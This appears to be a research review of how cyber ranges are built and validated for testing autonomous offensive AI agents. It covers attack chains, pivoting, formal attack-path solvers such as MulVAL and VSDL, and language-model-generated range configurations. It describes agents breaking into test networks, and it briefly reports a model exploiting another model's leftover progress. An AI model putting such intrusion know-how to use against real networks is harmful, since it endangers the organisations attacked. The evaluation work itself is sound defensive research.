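# Generating Realistic and Internally Consistent Cyber Ranges for Evaluating Autonomous Offensive Agents

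## What a cyber range is and what makes one a valid test

A cyber range is an isolated computer network, made of real or imitated machines, where people run attacks and measure the results without harming anyone outside it. Ranges predate the current interest in AI. Early this century DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned a National Cyber Range of fewer than 1,000 machines, where the armed forces could test attack and defence tools in repeatable experiments. According to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, training has probably become the largest market for ranges since then.

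A newer use of cyber ranges is to evaluate autonomous offensive agents. An agent is a language model inside a program that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output to it, repeating until the model stops or reaches a set limit. An offensive agent tries to break into a network, and an autonomous one does so without human help. Governments and AI developers want to know how far such an agent would get inside an ordinary organisation. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests models for this, often before their release. Evaluators cannot release an agent on a company without its knowledge, so they test it on a range instead. The score is evidence about real companies only to the extent that the range resembles them and works as its builders believe.

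### From the internet to a database

A network is a set of computers, called hosts, that can send messages to one another. Hosts offer services, which are programs that wait for messages and answer them, such as a web server that returns pages or a database that returns records. Administrators usually divide a network into subnets, or groups of hosts with neighbouring addresses, and put a firewall between them to allow certain connections and block the rest.

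A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets somebody make it do something its makers never intended, such as running a stranger's commands. Publicly known vulnerabilities are numbered in a shared catalogue, the CVE list. A misconfiguration is a mistake in how a program is set up, such as leaving the factory password working or a folder of secrets open to all staff, even though the program itself may be sound. Some misconfigurations are harder to spot. AISI describes one that took five consecutive steps to exploit and gave an ordinary user access to other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the path, but they thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

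A fictional engineering firm of 40 people has three servers, each in its own subnet. The web server faces the internet and hosts the firm's public pages and a portal where clients download finished drawings. Two office staff keep it up to date. The document server is internal. On it, 28 engineers store drawings and calculations, and six project managers keep their contracts. The database holds hours worked, costs and client records. Three people in accounts use it every day, but only through forms on the document server. The fortieth employee is the administrator, who looks after everything.

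The firewall follows the same pattern. A stranger on the internet can connect only to the web server. The web server can connect to the document server, because it fetches the drawings that clients download, and the document server can connect to the database. Staff laptops sit in an office subnet and can reach the document server. The administrator's laptop can reach all three machines.

Suppose an attacker's objective is the cost record of one project. The attacker cannot reach the database from outside, but a vulnerability in the portal software lets them run commands on the web server. This gives them a foothold, a machine on which to act. From the web server, they can reach the document server and log in with an old maintenance account that still has its factory password. Using one compromised machine to reach another that was unreachable before is called a pivot. The attacker then makes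 a second pivot, using a database password from a settings file on the document server to log in to the database from there.

The whole series, in which each compromise makes the next one possible, is called an attack chain. A chain that the range's designers put in on purpose is called a planted path. The engineers' laptops, which play no part in the chain, are background hosts.

Each step in an attack chain must also make the next one possible. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that assembles ranges from ready-made vulnerable machines, distinguishes two ways this can fail. First, a successful compromise may not give the attacker the capability the next step requires, such as reading files, running commands or reaching a subnet. If the flaw in the portal only let the attacker read files, they could not launch attacks from the web server that depend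 on running commands there. Second, the network may not meet an attack's runtime conditions, such as having a tool installed or allowing the attacked machine to connect back to the attacker. A firewall rule that blocks the return connection stops an attack that needs it, even if the capabilities match.

### Emulation and simulation

An evaluator can build the engineering firm by emulation or by simulation. Emulation runs the firm's real software, such as the portal and the database, on virtual machines or in containers. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer, including its operating system, inside a larger one, while a container is a lighter package that shares the core of the larger machine's operating system. Simulation runs none of the firm's software and only computes what it would do. A program keeps a list of hosts and a set of rules, and the agent chooses from a menu of moves.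 One rule might be that an attack on the portal succeeds if the attacker can reach the web server.

Simulated attacks run quickly and take little compute, which suits learning methods that need very many attempts. But a simulation includes only the attacks somebody wrote down, and language-model agents improvise. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, describe an agent that used a standard attack toolkit against a service and failed in one run, then wrote its own working attack on the same service in another. A simulation would have needed a rule for that attack in advance. The ranges in *AgentCyberRange*, those of Jiang and colleagues and those of AISI all run real software, although AISI and the press often call the networks "simulated".

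Ghanem explained that AISI chose virtual machines over containers because containers make it hard to install realistic monitoring or to include anything other than Linux, and company networks are full of Windows machines. Some ranges add physical equipment. For NATO's Locked Shields exercise, the training body SANS combined close to 70 industrial control devices with 100 virtual machines, according to Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise*.

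### One evaluation run

Before a run, a program deploys a fresh copy of the network and checks that the hosts and services respond. It also places a marker on each machine the attacker has to compromise, to track progress. The network is isolated from the outside so that the attack cannot spread and the attacker cannot look up published solutions. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI switched off internet access for its most recent range.

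The agent begins on its own machine, commonly one running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes security-testing tools. This machine may be outside the organisation's network or inside it, on the assumption that the attacker has already gained access. The starting position changes what the run measures. In AISI's recent range, a misconfigured router let the agents skip the outward-facing hosts altogether, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

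The next part is the instruction to the agent, which for the engineering firm might consist of the web server's address and a request for the cost record of a named project. Jiang and colleagues test agents at three levels of help. At the first level, the agent gets only the entry address and the objective. The second adds a map of the network, and the third also adds the services to attack, the CVE numbers of their vulnerabilities and any login details required.

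The agent then works in turns, writing a command and reading the output, until it reaches the objective, gives up or exhausts its budget. Evaluators set that budget in turns, hours or tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Jiang and colleagues allowed 300 turns and one hour. Liu and colleagues allowed 500 steps and two hours on their multi-host ranges, and AISI allowed 100 million tokens in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

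An agent's result on a range depends on its token and time limits. AISI found that a higher token limit raised its estimates of what models can do, so earlier estimates at lower limits were probably too low. The Decoder reports that, across 289 software and cyber tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a human expert one minute, millions on an hour's job and billions on a week's job. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest attacks first, whatever the agent's skill. On AISI's recent range, the better of two successful models, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed 15.4 hours in its median run. With a one-hour limit, most or all of those runs would have counted as failures.

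A separate program, the verifier, scores each run without relying on the agent's own account. Liu and colleagues' verifier looks for markers on each host, including one in the administrator's directory that distinguishes full control from an ordinary user's access. Jiang and colleagues place a hidden objective on each vulnerable machine and count them in order. An agent that compromised the firm's web server and document server but not its database would score zero for end-to-end success and two thirds for progress along the chain. Because the same agent can perform differently from one run to the next, evaluators repeat the run, and they reset the network in between so that no agent benefits from an earlier attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model saved time and money by using the progress a different model had left behind on the target.

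### Single puzzles, single ranges

Much of the earlier testing used capture-the-flag tasks, which come from a competitive hobby. The player connects to a vulnerable server and looks for a secret string, the flag. Grading is easy because the string is either right or wrong. Ghanem notes that the target is usually one Linux server or a handful of containers that can all reach each other, so a quick scan shows the whole layout. He adds that false trails and monitoring for intruders are rare. The tasks also leave out the tedious part of an intrusion, finding out what is on the network and which of it matters, because competitors would not enjoy it. He suspects that the interesting differences between people and models lie in this part.

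A multi-host range tests whether an agent can combine individual tasks into a longer attack. In AISI's April 2026 figures, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level flag tasks but completed a 32-step corporate network range in only three of ten attempts. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ in length and budget as well as in the number of hosts. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* points the same way, though Irregular is a company that builds such evaluations. Irregular found that models often complete individual tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own errors.

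Even a good range becomes less useful as a test if it is the only one. Developers may train on it, deliberately or because descriptions of it have spread. Players have published so many solutions to public flag tasks that Ghanem regards those tasks as leaked. Strong models also saturate a range, meaning they all score near the top and can no longer be distinguished by score. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both ranges AISI then had. AISI then spent five months preparing a harder one, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

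A more basic problem is that an agent's result on one network is of little use in predicting its result on another. On some of the eight ranges of Liu and colleagues, the best agents compromised nearly every machine, and on others they got no further than the entry point. An evaluator with only one of those ranges could honestly have reported either result, depending on the range. *Laying the Groundwork for Cybersecurity Autonomy* (Drašar, Ruman and Sadlek, 2026) therefore calls varied methods of generating scenarios critical to progress on autonomous agents. A generator often starts from a template, which is a network layout with slots for services and vulnerabilities, and can fill the same template in hundreds of ways. This variety does not ensure that the resulting ranges are valid tests.

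### Deployable, solvable, internally consistent, realistic

A range is a valid test when an agent's success or failure on it means what the evaluators take it to mean. Four properties affect validity, and having one does not guarantee the next.

A range is deployable if every machine and service starts and is reachable as specified. For the engineering firm, a short script can confirm that the portal is reachable from the internet, the database is not, and the document server can log in to the database.

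A range is solvable if a person or program has completed at least one attack chain to the objective in the deployed network. Suppose the firm's three servers all run perfectly, but the attack on the portal needs a return connection that the firewall forbids. The range is deployable, but every agent will score zero on it, which an evaluator could mistake for evidence that the agents lack offensive skill. Jiang and colleagues examined 200 generated networks whose steps fitted together on paper. In 190 of them, every node and service ran correctly, yet an agent given the attack instructions could complete the attack in only 120, even with retries. An agent's failure does not prove that a network is unsolvable, since a second model solved 12 of 150 networks that the first had failed to solve. A range can also be solvable without a planted attack path. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2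 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the Zero Energy range had no planted path, and both models solved it in every completed run.

Internal consistency means that facts such as accounts, names, dates, software versions and documents agree across machines. The firm's attack chain could work from end to end even though a handover note on the document server names an administrator who has no account anywhere, and the portal mentions a client who is not in the database. An agent that reads the note and tries the name wastes turns. An agent that is given the instructions to check the range doesn't need the note, so the check can succeed without revealing the fault. Ghanem thinks that procedural tools tend to lose this consistency. They select attack steps from a set and combine them, but a document on one host that reveals the layout of another is very hard to arrange unless somebody designs the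 network as a whole.

A range is realistic if it resembles the networks organisations run, in the respects that affect an attack. The firm's records could all match even though its 40 employees have never logged in, each folder holds exactly one file, and the only weak password on the network leads to the database. A competent attacker would find that password quickly because there is nothing else to find. Help Net Security notes that even AISI's five-month range had no real users, no cloud services and no leftovers from older systems. Making a range more consistent can also make it less realistic. A real firm's website may still list an engineer who left in March, and the same oversight may have left the engineer's account open for an attacker to use. A generator that forces every fact to match would remove such contradictions.

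## Formal models: proving on paper that an attack path exists

Running an agent against a finished range is a slow way to find out whether the range can be solved, and a failed run doesn't settle the question. Before building the range, an evaluator can check whether the planned network contains an attack path. They describe the network as a list of facts, add rules for what an attacker can do with those facts, and use a program to determine whether the attacker can reach the objective. Even if the description contains a path, the machines built from it may behave differently.

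The method comes from defence. In the early 2000s, system administrators spent part of every day reading bug reports and judging which ones mattered on their own network. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) described a program that could make this judgement for thousands of machines at once.

### Facts and rules

MulVAL uses Datalog, a logic-programming language with only facts and rules. A fact is a statement, such as that a particular machine runs a particular web server under a particular account. A rule says that a conclusion holds whenever all its conditions do. Most of the facts come from existing tools. A scanner on each host lists the services and vulnerable programs, a public database supplies what an attacker gains from each vulnerability, and a firewall tool can list the permitted connections. The administrator enters the rest by hand, such as who has which account and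 who may see which data. The rules describe general kinds of attack, so a new bug report usually adds facts without changing the rules.

Four simplified rules are enough for the engineering firm. A and B stand for any two machines, and P for any password.

```
(1)  reach(B)  if  run(A)    and  allowed(A, B)
(2)  run(B)    if  reach(B)  and  flaw(B, run)
(3)  run(B)    if  reach(B)  and  accepts(B, P)  and  know(P)
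(4)  know(P)   if  run(A)    and  stores(A, P)
```

reach(B) means the attacker can connect to B, and run(B) means they can run commands on it, or queries if B is the database. Rule 1 covers pivoting and rule 2 covers exploiting a vulnerability. Both are simplified from MulVAL's rules. Rules 3 and 4 are additions, because the firm's attack chain depends on passwords.

The chain depends on nine facts. The attacker can run commands on their own machine and knows the factory password, which anyone can look up. The firewall allows connections from the attacker's machine to the web server, from the web server to the document server, and from the document server to the database. The web server's portal has a flaw that lets an attacker run commands. The document server accepts the factory password and stores the database password, which the database accepts. The program derives seven conclusions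 from these facts.

| Step | Conclusion | Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reach(web server) | 1 | The firewall lets the attacker's machine connect |
| 2 | run(web server) | 2 | Step 1 and the flaw in the portal |
| 3 | reach(document server) | 1 | Step 2 and a permitted connection |
| 4 | run(document server) | 3 | Step 3 and the factory password |
| 5 | know(database password) | 4 | Step 4 and the settings file |
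| 6 | reach(database) | 1 | Step 4 and a permitted connection |
| 7 | run(database) | 3 | Steps 5 and 6 |

No rule produces anything new after step 7, so the program stops. The cost record is in the database, which means the attacker can get it.

An attack graph is this derivation drawn as a diagram, with an arrow from each fact or conclusion to whatever it helped to produce. The graph distinguishes conditions that an attacker needs together from those that are alternatives. For example, step 7 needs both the password and the connection. If the document server's software also had a flaw, step 4 would have two alternative sets of arrows, one through rule 2 and one through rule 3.

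Ou and colleagues tried MulVAL on part of a real network with about 700 users. The scanner found four vulnerabilities on the shared workstations, but only one, in an image library, gave an outsider a way to the users' files. Only logged-in users, whom the organisation trusted, could exploit the other three. The administrators patched the library and could leave the others, because patching those would have required a reboot. Ou and colleagues then added two invented flaws to the description, one on the web server and one on the file server. MulVAL found a path in which an attacker exploits both flaws, tampers with programs that the workstations load from the file server, and waits for an innocent user to run one. Nobody had entered this path; MulVAL derived it from general rules about file sharing and about people running programs.

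MulVAL is also fast. On a desktop computer of the time, the analysis took 0.08 seconds for the real network, 3.85 seconds for 1,000 hosts and 15.8 seconds for 2,000. This speed depends on the assumption of monotonicity, that gaining access never makes a later attack harder. A conclusion then stays true once the program has derived it, and the order of the attacker's moves doesn't matter. The number of conclusions grows as a polynomial in the size of the network, while a method that followed every possible sequence of events could face exponentially many sequences. MulVAL's model leaves out the setbacks that real attackers sometimes have, such as crashing the service they are attacking or locking an account with too many wrong passwords.

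### Working back from the objective

An administrator starts with a network and wants to know what an attacker could reach in it, whereas a range designer starts with what the attacker should be able to reach and needs a network to match. A program called a solver can search for such a network, much as some game designers use solvers to lay out levels that a player can finish. The designer lists the choices that are still open, such as the software on the web server, and the conditions that the network must meet. The solver either finds a complete set of choices that meets every condition, called a model, or reports that none exists, in which case the description is unsatisfiable.

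Costa, Russo and Armando (2020), in *Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL*, applied this to whole networks. The designer writes a description in VSDL, a language for specifying networks, hardware, software, data, users and changes over time. The description can leave details open, for example by requiring a phone to run either of two Android versions and have a disk of at most 8 GB. The designer can also require a machine to have a particular vulnerability, identified by its CVE number. A compiler looks up the affected software in the US National Vulnerability Database and replaces the CVE number with a list of versions, any of which meets the requirement.

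The compiler then turns the description into statements about whole numbers and true-or-false values. It adds the limits of the designer's cloud account and common-sense conditions, such as that two machines on one network cannot share an address. The solver, CVC4, decides whether any assignment of values satisfies all these constraints. If one does, another program converts it into scripts that build the disk images and create the machines and networks. If none does, the description either contradicts itself or needs more computing power than the account allows. Running the solver again without the account limits shows which. The 2020 paper does not report solving times.

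The solver does only what the stated conditions require. In the published example, the designer asked for a server with a disk larger than 200 GB, and the solver returned one that was one megabyte larger. The designer also asked for a phone to leave the laboratory network within 40 minutes, and the solver set it to leave after one. Costa and colleagues point out that zero minutes would also have met the condition, which would mean the phone was never on the network. They recommend inspecting the result and tightening the description if the result looks too simple.

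A successful VSDL run proves that a network with the requested vulnerabilities can exist, but not that an attacker can get through it. If a designer described the engineering firm with all three weaknesses and a firewall that blocked every route between them, the solver would accept the description. Costa and colleagues leave attack trees, which break an attack's goal into sub-goals, to future work.

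*Alpaca* (Eckroth, Chen and colleagues, 2019) starts with the attack path and generates targets from it. The tool is written in Prolog, a larger language that includes Datalog. It takes a starting state, a goal state and any required parameters. In one of the project's examples, the attacker starts with access to a database and must gain full control of the machine, and a parameter sets the length of a password. ALPACA searches a catalogue of vulnerabilities for sets that lead from the start to the goal, with each step supplying what a later one needs. It arranges each set as a lattice, a diagram showing which vulnerabilities depend on which others. It then outputs a folder of configuration files for each lattice, so one request can produce several different targets.

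*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) reports that ALPACA outputs a single virtual machine. ALPACA could generate something like the firm's document server, with several ways to get from an ordinary login to full control, but not the pivots to and from that server.

In a third approach, also developed by the VSDL researchers, people design the range and a program uses logic to check the design. *Scenario design and validation for next generation cyber ranges* (Russo, Costa and Armando, 2018) takes as input a set of goals and a description of the scenario, written in an extension of an industry standard for cloud applications. It translates the description into Datalog, and the Datalog program decides whether the goals follow. If they don't, the design goes back for changes. Otherwise, the range can deploy automatically, and the proof becomes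 a list of tests for the deployed machines. In the firm's case, step 3 of the derivation would become an attempt to connect from the web server to the document server. *Building next generation Cyber Ranges with CRACK* (Russo and Armando, 2020) extends this into a framework, CRACK, which checks a scenario against its training objectives before deployment and tests the running system against its specification afterwards. Turning the proof into tests is an advantage over VSDL and ALPACA, because the proof alone covers only the description.

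### Generating thousands of networks

Skandylas and Asplund generate whole networks, with obstacles and objectives for the attacker. Their example input has seven lines, which specify a type of network layout, three subsystems and some constraints, such as that the login service must be present if the other two are. Each subsystem follows a template called an architectural style. The style for a web application lists roles, such as web server, client and database, and the programs that can fill each one. It also lists the vulnerabilities in those programs, with the capability an attacker needs to exploit each one and the capability they gain.

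The model finder Alloy generates the possible networks by translating the constraints into a Boolean formula and finding every solution up to a size limit. Each solution specifies how the subsystems connect and which program fills each role. The generator adds vulnerabilities and capabilities afterwards, so Alloy's solutions don't contain an attack path or prove whether one exists.

That proof comes from two simpler algorithms. The first places locks and keys, an idea from video games. A lock closes off part of the network, and its key is something like a password stored elsewhere. The locks divide the network into separate pieces. The algorithm picks one piece as the attacker's starting area, puts a key there, opens the matching lock and joins on the pieces behind it. It then repeats the process, placing each new key somewhere in the enlarged area, so the attacker can reach every key before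 needing it.

The second algorithm works inside each subsystem. It starts with the attacker's initial capabilities, carries out every task whose requirements they meet, adds the capabilities those tasks give, and repeats until nothing changes. This is the same procedure as the firm's seven-step derivation. The generator then puts keys and objectives only where the attacker can obtain them with the resulting capabilities, so it never has to repair an unsolvable network. This reduces control over the test, because if a weakness in the middle of the network leads nowhere, the objective may end up in front of it, which makes the attack shorter.

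Generating 25 networks took 46 seconds, and generating 125 took 1,000 seconds. Alloy took only about 2.6 seconds in either case. Placing the locks, keys and objectives across the network took between 84% and 97% of the time, and this step took four times as long for 100 networks as for 50. The work for each network should be about the same, so the disproportionate increase probably comes from how the program handles batches rather than the difficulty of the proof.

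From five subsystems with 13 machines in all, the generator can produce 27 layouts and 15,552 networks. From 12 subsystems with 32 machines in all, it can produce 19,974 layouts and about 11.5 million networks. These totals make the variety look larger than it is. Apart from two apparent misprints, the published table always lists 576 times as many networks as layouts. If each subsystem could have its own choice of software, that factor would grow with the size of the network. Subsystems of the same type in a network probably all share the same contents, so nearly all the variety added in larger networks is in the wiring.

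### A network that the solver rejects

Suppose the flaw in the firm's portal lets an attacker read files on the web server but not run commands. The fact flaw(web server, run) becomes flaw(web server, read), and everything else stays the same. Step 1 still works because the attacker can connect to the web server. Step 2 fails because rule 2 requires a flaw that lets the attacker run commands, and the attacker knows no password that the web server accepts. Without step 2, rule 1 cannot produce reach(document server), so the derivation ends after step 1.

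A solver would report this description as unsatisfiable if run(database) were required to follow from it. The web server is vulnerable as specified and the document server still accepts its factory password, so neither is faulty by itself. The fault is that what one step gives doesn't match what the next one needs. Jiang and colleagues' RangeFactory also checks for this match when it joins vulnerable machines together.

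If the designer has fixed every detail, the solver can only reject the network. If some details are open, it can choose a repair. Three repairs would restore the path:

- The solver could choose another version of the portal, one with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands. The chain would then be the same as before.
- It could change the firewall so that the internet can connect to the document server. The attacker would then log in there directly with the factory password. The chain would lose its first pivot, and the web server would become a background host.
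- It could keep the flaw that only reads files and store a password on the web server that the web server itself accepts. The attacker would read the password, log in and continue as before.

The first two repairs each change a single fact, so a solver could return either. The difference matters a great deal to an evaluator because the second repair makes the test much easier. To rule out the second, the designer has to add a condition that the attacker must pass through the web server.

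The third repair works only if the rules allow an attacker to learn a password from a file they can read. Rule 4 requires the ability to run commands, so the solver would need another rule. The original MulVAL similarly had no rules for vulnerabilities that only leak or alter data, because the public database did not record precisely what an attacker could learn or change. Its rules covered 169 of 202 catalogued Red Hat Linux vulnerabilities, or 84%. Ou and colleagues thought the rest were less common targets in multi-step attacks. A generator using MulVAL's original rules would reject the third repair, although a competent attacker could easily exploit it. An "unsatisfiable" result therefore means only that no path exists under the rules as written.

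### Facts nobody wrote down

A completed proof shows that every step has what it needs, as far as the description goes, and the check takes seconds rather than the hours an agent might need. It establishes little about conditions outside the description. For example, the firm's nine facts leave out the return connection that the attack on the portal may need. If the firewall blocks that connection, all seven steps still look correct on paper. The designer can add the return connection to rule 2, but only after somebody has thought of it. Jiang and colleagues' generated networks show how often a match on paper is not enough.

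Skandylas and Asplund claim guaranteed solvability without conditions only for their simulated networks, where the simulator follows the same rules as the proof. For virtual machines, they add two conditions: a working exploit must exist for each vulnerability, and no exploit may crash a host or break a connection. The second condition is MulVAL's monotonicity assumption, which is harder to guarantee with real software.

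The written facts can also be wrong. Some errors are easy to notice. One of the example constraints that Costa and colleagues print should restrict a network's addresses to a range, but its two inequality signs are reversed, so an address would have to be both below the bottom of the range and above the top. A solver would reject the description, and the designer would then look for the mistake.

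Other errors go undetected. Two of the three architectural styles that Skandylas and Asplund print misspell the name of a database program in the entry for its vulnerability. If the generator uses the same text and matches names exactly, that program never receives the vulnerability. Instead of reporting an error, the generator would treat the database as secure and put the objective somewhere else, and every network would still be solvable.

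### Proving that there is no other path

A proof that a path exists does not show that the attacker has to take it. Under rules like the firm's, an extra fact can add routes but never remove one, so every background host or extra service could create a shortcut.

This could happen with Skandylas and Asplund's locks. In their virtual machines, a lock consists of firewall rules and login checks, and some of those rules are on routers. The generator also gives routers known vulnerabilities. An attacker who took over a router might be able to change its rules and pass the lock without the key. The proof shows that the attacker can get the key before reaching the lock, but not that they need the key to pass it. Skandylas and Asplund measure difficulty by the number of tasks required to complete all the objectives, and such a shortcut would make that number too high.

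One reply is that the same model can prove that no other path exists. MulVAL was originally built for a similar purpose: the administrator lists who may access which data, and MulVAL treats any other access as a violation. After finding the route through the two invented flaws, Ou and colleagues moved the web pages to the web server, blocked connections into the internal network and ran the program again. It found no violations, which amounts to a proof that the model contained none.

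A range designer can use this to test a planted path by removing one weakness at a time and repeating the derivation. At the firm, removing the portal flaw ends the derivation at the web server. Without the factory password, the attacker can connect to the document server but not log in. Without the stored database password, the attacker can connect to the database but not query it. The objective can't be derived in any of these cases, so every path in the model uses all three planted weaknesses. If it could still be derived after a removal, the remaining derivation would show the designer the shortcut. At MulVAL's speeds, repeating the derivation would add only seconds or minutes, even for a large network.

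A proof of absence is much more fragile than a proof of existence. If the designer forgets to list an open connection, the planted path still works, and the proof that it exists still holds. But the program treats every unlisted connection as forbidden, so the same omission can make a proof of absence worthless. For example, the firm's nine facts leave out the administrator's laptop. Suppose the web server can connect to the laptop, which also accepts the factory password and has a saved login for the database. An attacker could then skip the document server, but the three removals would still give the same results because the laptop isn't in the model.

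Ou and colleagues offer a partial safeguard by adding imaginary vulnerabilities. They assume that a program has an undiscovered flaw and rerun MulVAL's analysis, doing this for each program in turn. For 1,000 hosts running 20 kinds of program, this took 12 seconds with one imaginary flaw and 273 seconds with two. The test can show an administrator how well a network would withstand newly discovered flaws, but it is less useful to a range designer. A single imaginary flaw in the document server's login program would let the attacker in without the factory password, and an attacker could bypass almost any planted step that involves a reachable program in the same way. A designer who insisted on passing this test would have to reject nearly every range. The test also covers only the programs on the list, so it would not reveal the administrator's laptop.

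Designers can make the list longer by scanning the deployed machines instead of relying on the plan, as MulVAL does with real networks. A scanner might find the laptop and its open login service, but it would find the saved database login only if somebody had programmed it to look for saved logins. The rules would also have to include a way for an attacker to use a saved login.

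## Deployment tests: whether a generated description becomes a working network

Testing an agent requires turning the network description into running machines. A solver can't check whether a disk image still downloads, whether two programs try to use the same port or whether a firewall has loaded its rules. A deployment test builds the network and checks what works.

Studies differ in how strictly they define a successful deployment. For the engineering firm, the weakest test is whether the range software accepts the file that describes the three servers, and a file can pass this test but fail all the others. A stronger test is whether the servers start. An even stronger test is whether the portal, the document server and the database answer connections, and whether the firewall allows the right connections and blocks the rest.

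### Random choice within rules

Early generators picked at random from lists that people had written. *Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) presents SecGen, which builds vulnerable virtual machines for teaching. An author specifies what each machine must have, and SecGen selects modules that match. The default specification requires a Linux machine with one flaw that gives a remote attacker an ordinary account and another that lets the attacker go from that account to full control. SecGen can use any two modules with those properties, so each run can produce a different machine.

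SecGen relies on the labels that module authors write. A vulnerability's label lists the access an attacker needs, the privilege they gain, and any modules it depends on or conflicts with. In 2017 SecGen had 24 vulnerability modules and 45 that generated content such as names, messages and passwords.

SecGen can also keep some facts consistent across machines by storing a generated value and reusing it. For the engineering firm, it could generate the company name and the 40 employees once, then pass them to the website, the user accounts and the documents, so that the names match. This works only for facts that the author has thought to pass on.

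SecGen makes all its random choices first and writes them to a project folder. Standard tools then build the machines from that folder, so an author can repeat a failed build with the same choices. Schreuders and colleagues give no success rate for these builds and instead offer students' use of them as evidence. Student teams audited generated networks in which they had to take over a web server before they could pivot to an intranet server and a desktop. At a one-day competition, 59 students attacked three generated machines, and the best team found 18 of the 21 flags, so at least those 18 were obtainable. Most complaints were about networking problems when teams set up the machines on their own laptops, which module labels can't prevent.

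The training platform SCORPION (Nespoli, Albaladejo-González et al., 2024, *SCORPION Cyber Range*) also randomises the layout. An instructor picks an environment and a level of complexity, which together determine the rule. The example rule for a simple smart home allows three to ten devices in one or two subnets, and each device has a 10% chance of being an attacker, 10% of being a victim and 80% of being neutral. The program places routers and switches first, linking each new one to a randomly chosen earlier one, sometimes through an intermediate device. It then attaches each remaining device to a random router or switch. Because each addition joins the existing network at a single point, there is always exactly one route between any two devices.

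SCORPION checks the random values for contradictions, such as a network that contains only attackers or a victim with no weakness. These checks are necessary because, if the program draws each role independently, a ten-device home has no victim about 35% of the time and a three-device home has none about 73% of the time.

SCORPION converts the finished layout into a file for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud machines from written specifications. Nespoli and colleagues don't report how many of these files produced working networks. Instead, they had 31 students, instructors and researchers watch a 16-minute video and fill in a questionnaire. The respondents gave the platform 82 out of 100 for usability. They also rated whether it allows realistic exercises, which is hard to judge from a video.

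*NASimJax* (2026) uses the same method in a simulator. It assigns properties at random, then enforces constraints so that every simulated network is solvable, but this doesn't guarantee that the same network would be solvable on real machines.

### Language models as authors

A language model can turn a plain-language request into a configuration for almost any network, whereas a random generator can only combine items from its lists. But the model's configuration may not work. According to Skandylas and Asplund, earlier attempts to generate scenarios with language models produced neither a running environment nor a machine-readable specification. Researchers who tried to deploy generated configurations found that most first drafts failed.

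Generated descriptions of cloud infrastructure also often fail to deploy on the first attempt. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) tested models on 153 real-world tasks that required a file describing cloud machines. Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7, both now old models, wrote a file that deployed on the first attempt in 30.2% and 26.8% of cases, respectively. Both reached 98% when given error feedback for up to 25 rounds. Setting up one machine is easier. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) cites an 86% success rate for Repo2Run, a tool that prepares a single container to run a program's tests. A network needs several such containers, and the files that describe them have to be consistent with each other.

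In *AgentCyTE*, Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues (2025) asked three models to write complete network files for cyber exercises in CORE, an open-source emulator that runs many small machines on one computer. Between 17% and 28% of the files passed validation and ran, depending on the model. In other early experiments, with extensive work on the prompts, 38.3% ran. Many files were well formed but had the wrong structure, because what CORE accepts depends on what the file already contains.

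Returning the error messages to the model wasn't enough, because the model tended to repeat corrections whether or not they had worked, and some repairs got stuck in loops. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore added an agent that proposes several explanations for an error and tries a different fix for each.

Repair worked better in ARCER (Lupinacci, Blefari et al., 2025). The system looks up relevant passages in a range platform's documentation, writes a configuration and sends it to the platform's syntax checker. If the checker finds errors, the model tries again. On ten simple requests, the model alone wrote no correct files, the model with the documentation wrote six, and the full system wrote ten. On 20 expert-written requests of increasing complexity, ARCER completed only four on the first attempt but 18 within three.

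A syntax check doesn't show whether a file describes the network the user wanted. The experts compared the 18 accepted files with the requests by hand and found mistakes in five, so 13 of the 20 were both accepted and faithful. In two of the five, ARCER had failed to set up something important, such as a requested attack. The other three mistakes were minor by the standards of a training exercise, as a changed username would be. But in a range for testing agents, a changed username could be serious. If the maintenance account on the engineering firm's document server had a different name, the factory login would fail and the attack chain would end.

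ARCER also can't tell in advance whether a request is possible. The platform used in the tests supports only one type of network layout. If a user asks for another, ARCER may write a file for it anyway, and the failure appears only when the platform tries to build the network.

In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, Kampakis, Rovai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write network files for NASim, a simulator of network attacks. Instead of repairing bad files, they discarded any that failed checks on connections, firewall rules and vulnerabilities, or that didn't run. About 40% of files were valid when the model filled in a template, 55% when it worked from a prompt alone, and 70% when it edited a complete example. These figures are approximate at best, because each method had 25 runs and neither 55% nor 70% of 25 is a whole number.

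The main cause of failure was inconsistency between two parts of the same file. NASim needs firewall entries in both directions for every link between subnets, and the model often wrote only one. Correcting the model in conversation seemed to make later files worse. After it fixed an error and was told to remember the result as a good example, its next files contained more subtle faults. Kampakis and colleagues give no numbers for this, but they concluded that providing a fixed example and automatically rejecting faulty files worked better than repairing them.

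The printed sample file contains this kind of disagreement. Its connection table links four pairs of subnets that have no firewall entry, while its firewall table permits traffic between a pair that isn't connected. One of the two target machines offers only SSH, a remote-login service, and no subnet connected to it is allowed to use SSH. If both tables were enforced, an attacker could never take over that machine.

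A reinforcement-learning attacker, which learns by trial and error, failed in its only run on the first generated network, which is how the printed sample file is labelled. Kampakis and colleagues attribute such failures to rewards being too rare to learn from. If the printed file is the one they tested, the attacker may instead have failed because the network had no solution. An attack script written by a language model reported success in all 1,000 of its runs, but the prompt had asked for a script that would emulate the network and print whether it was compromised, so the script may have followed looser rules than NASim does.

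### A catalogue between the model and the machines

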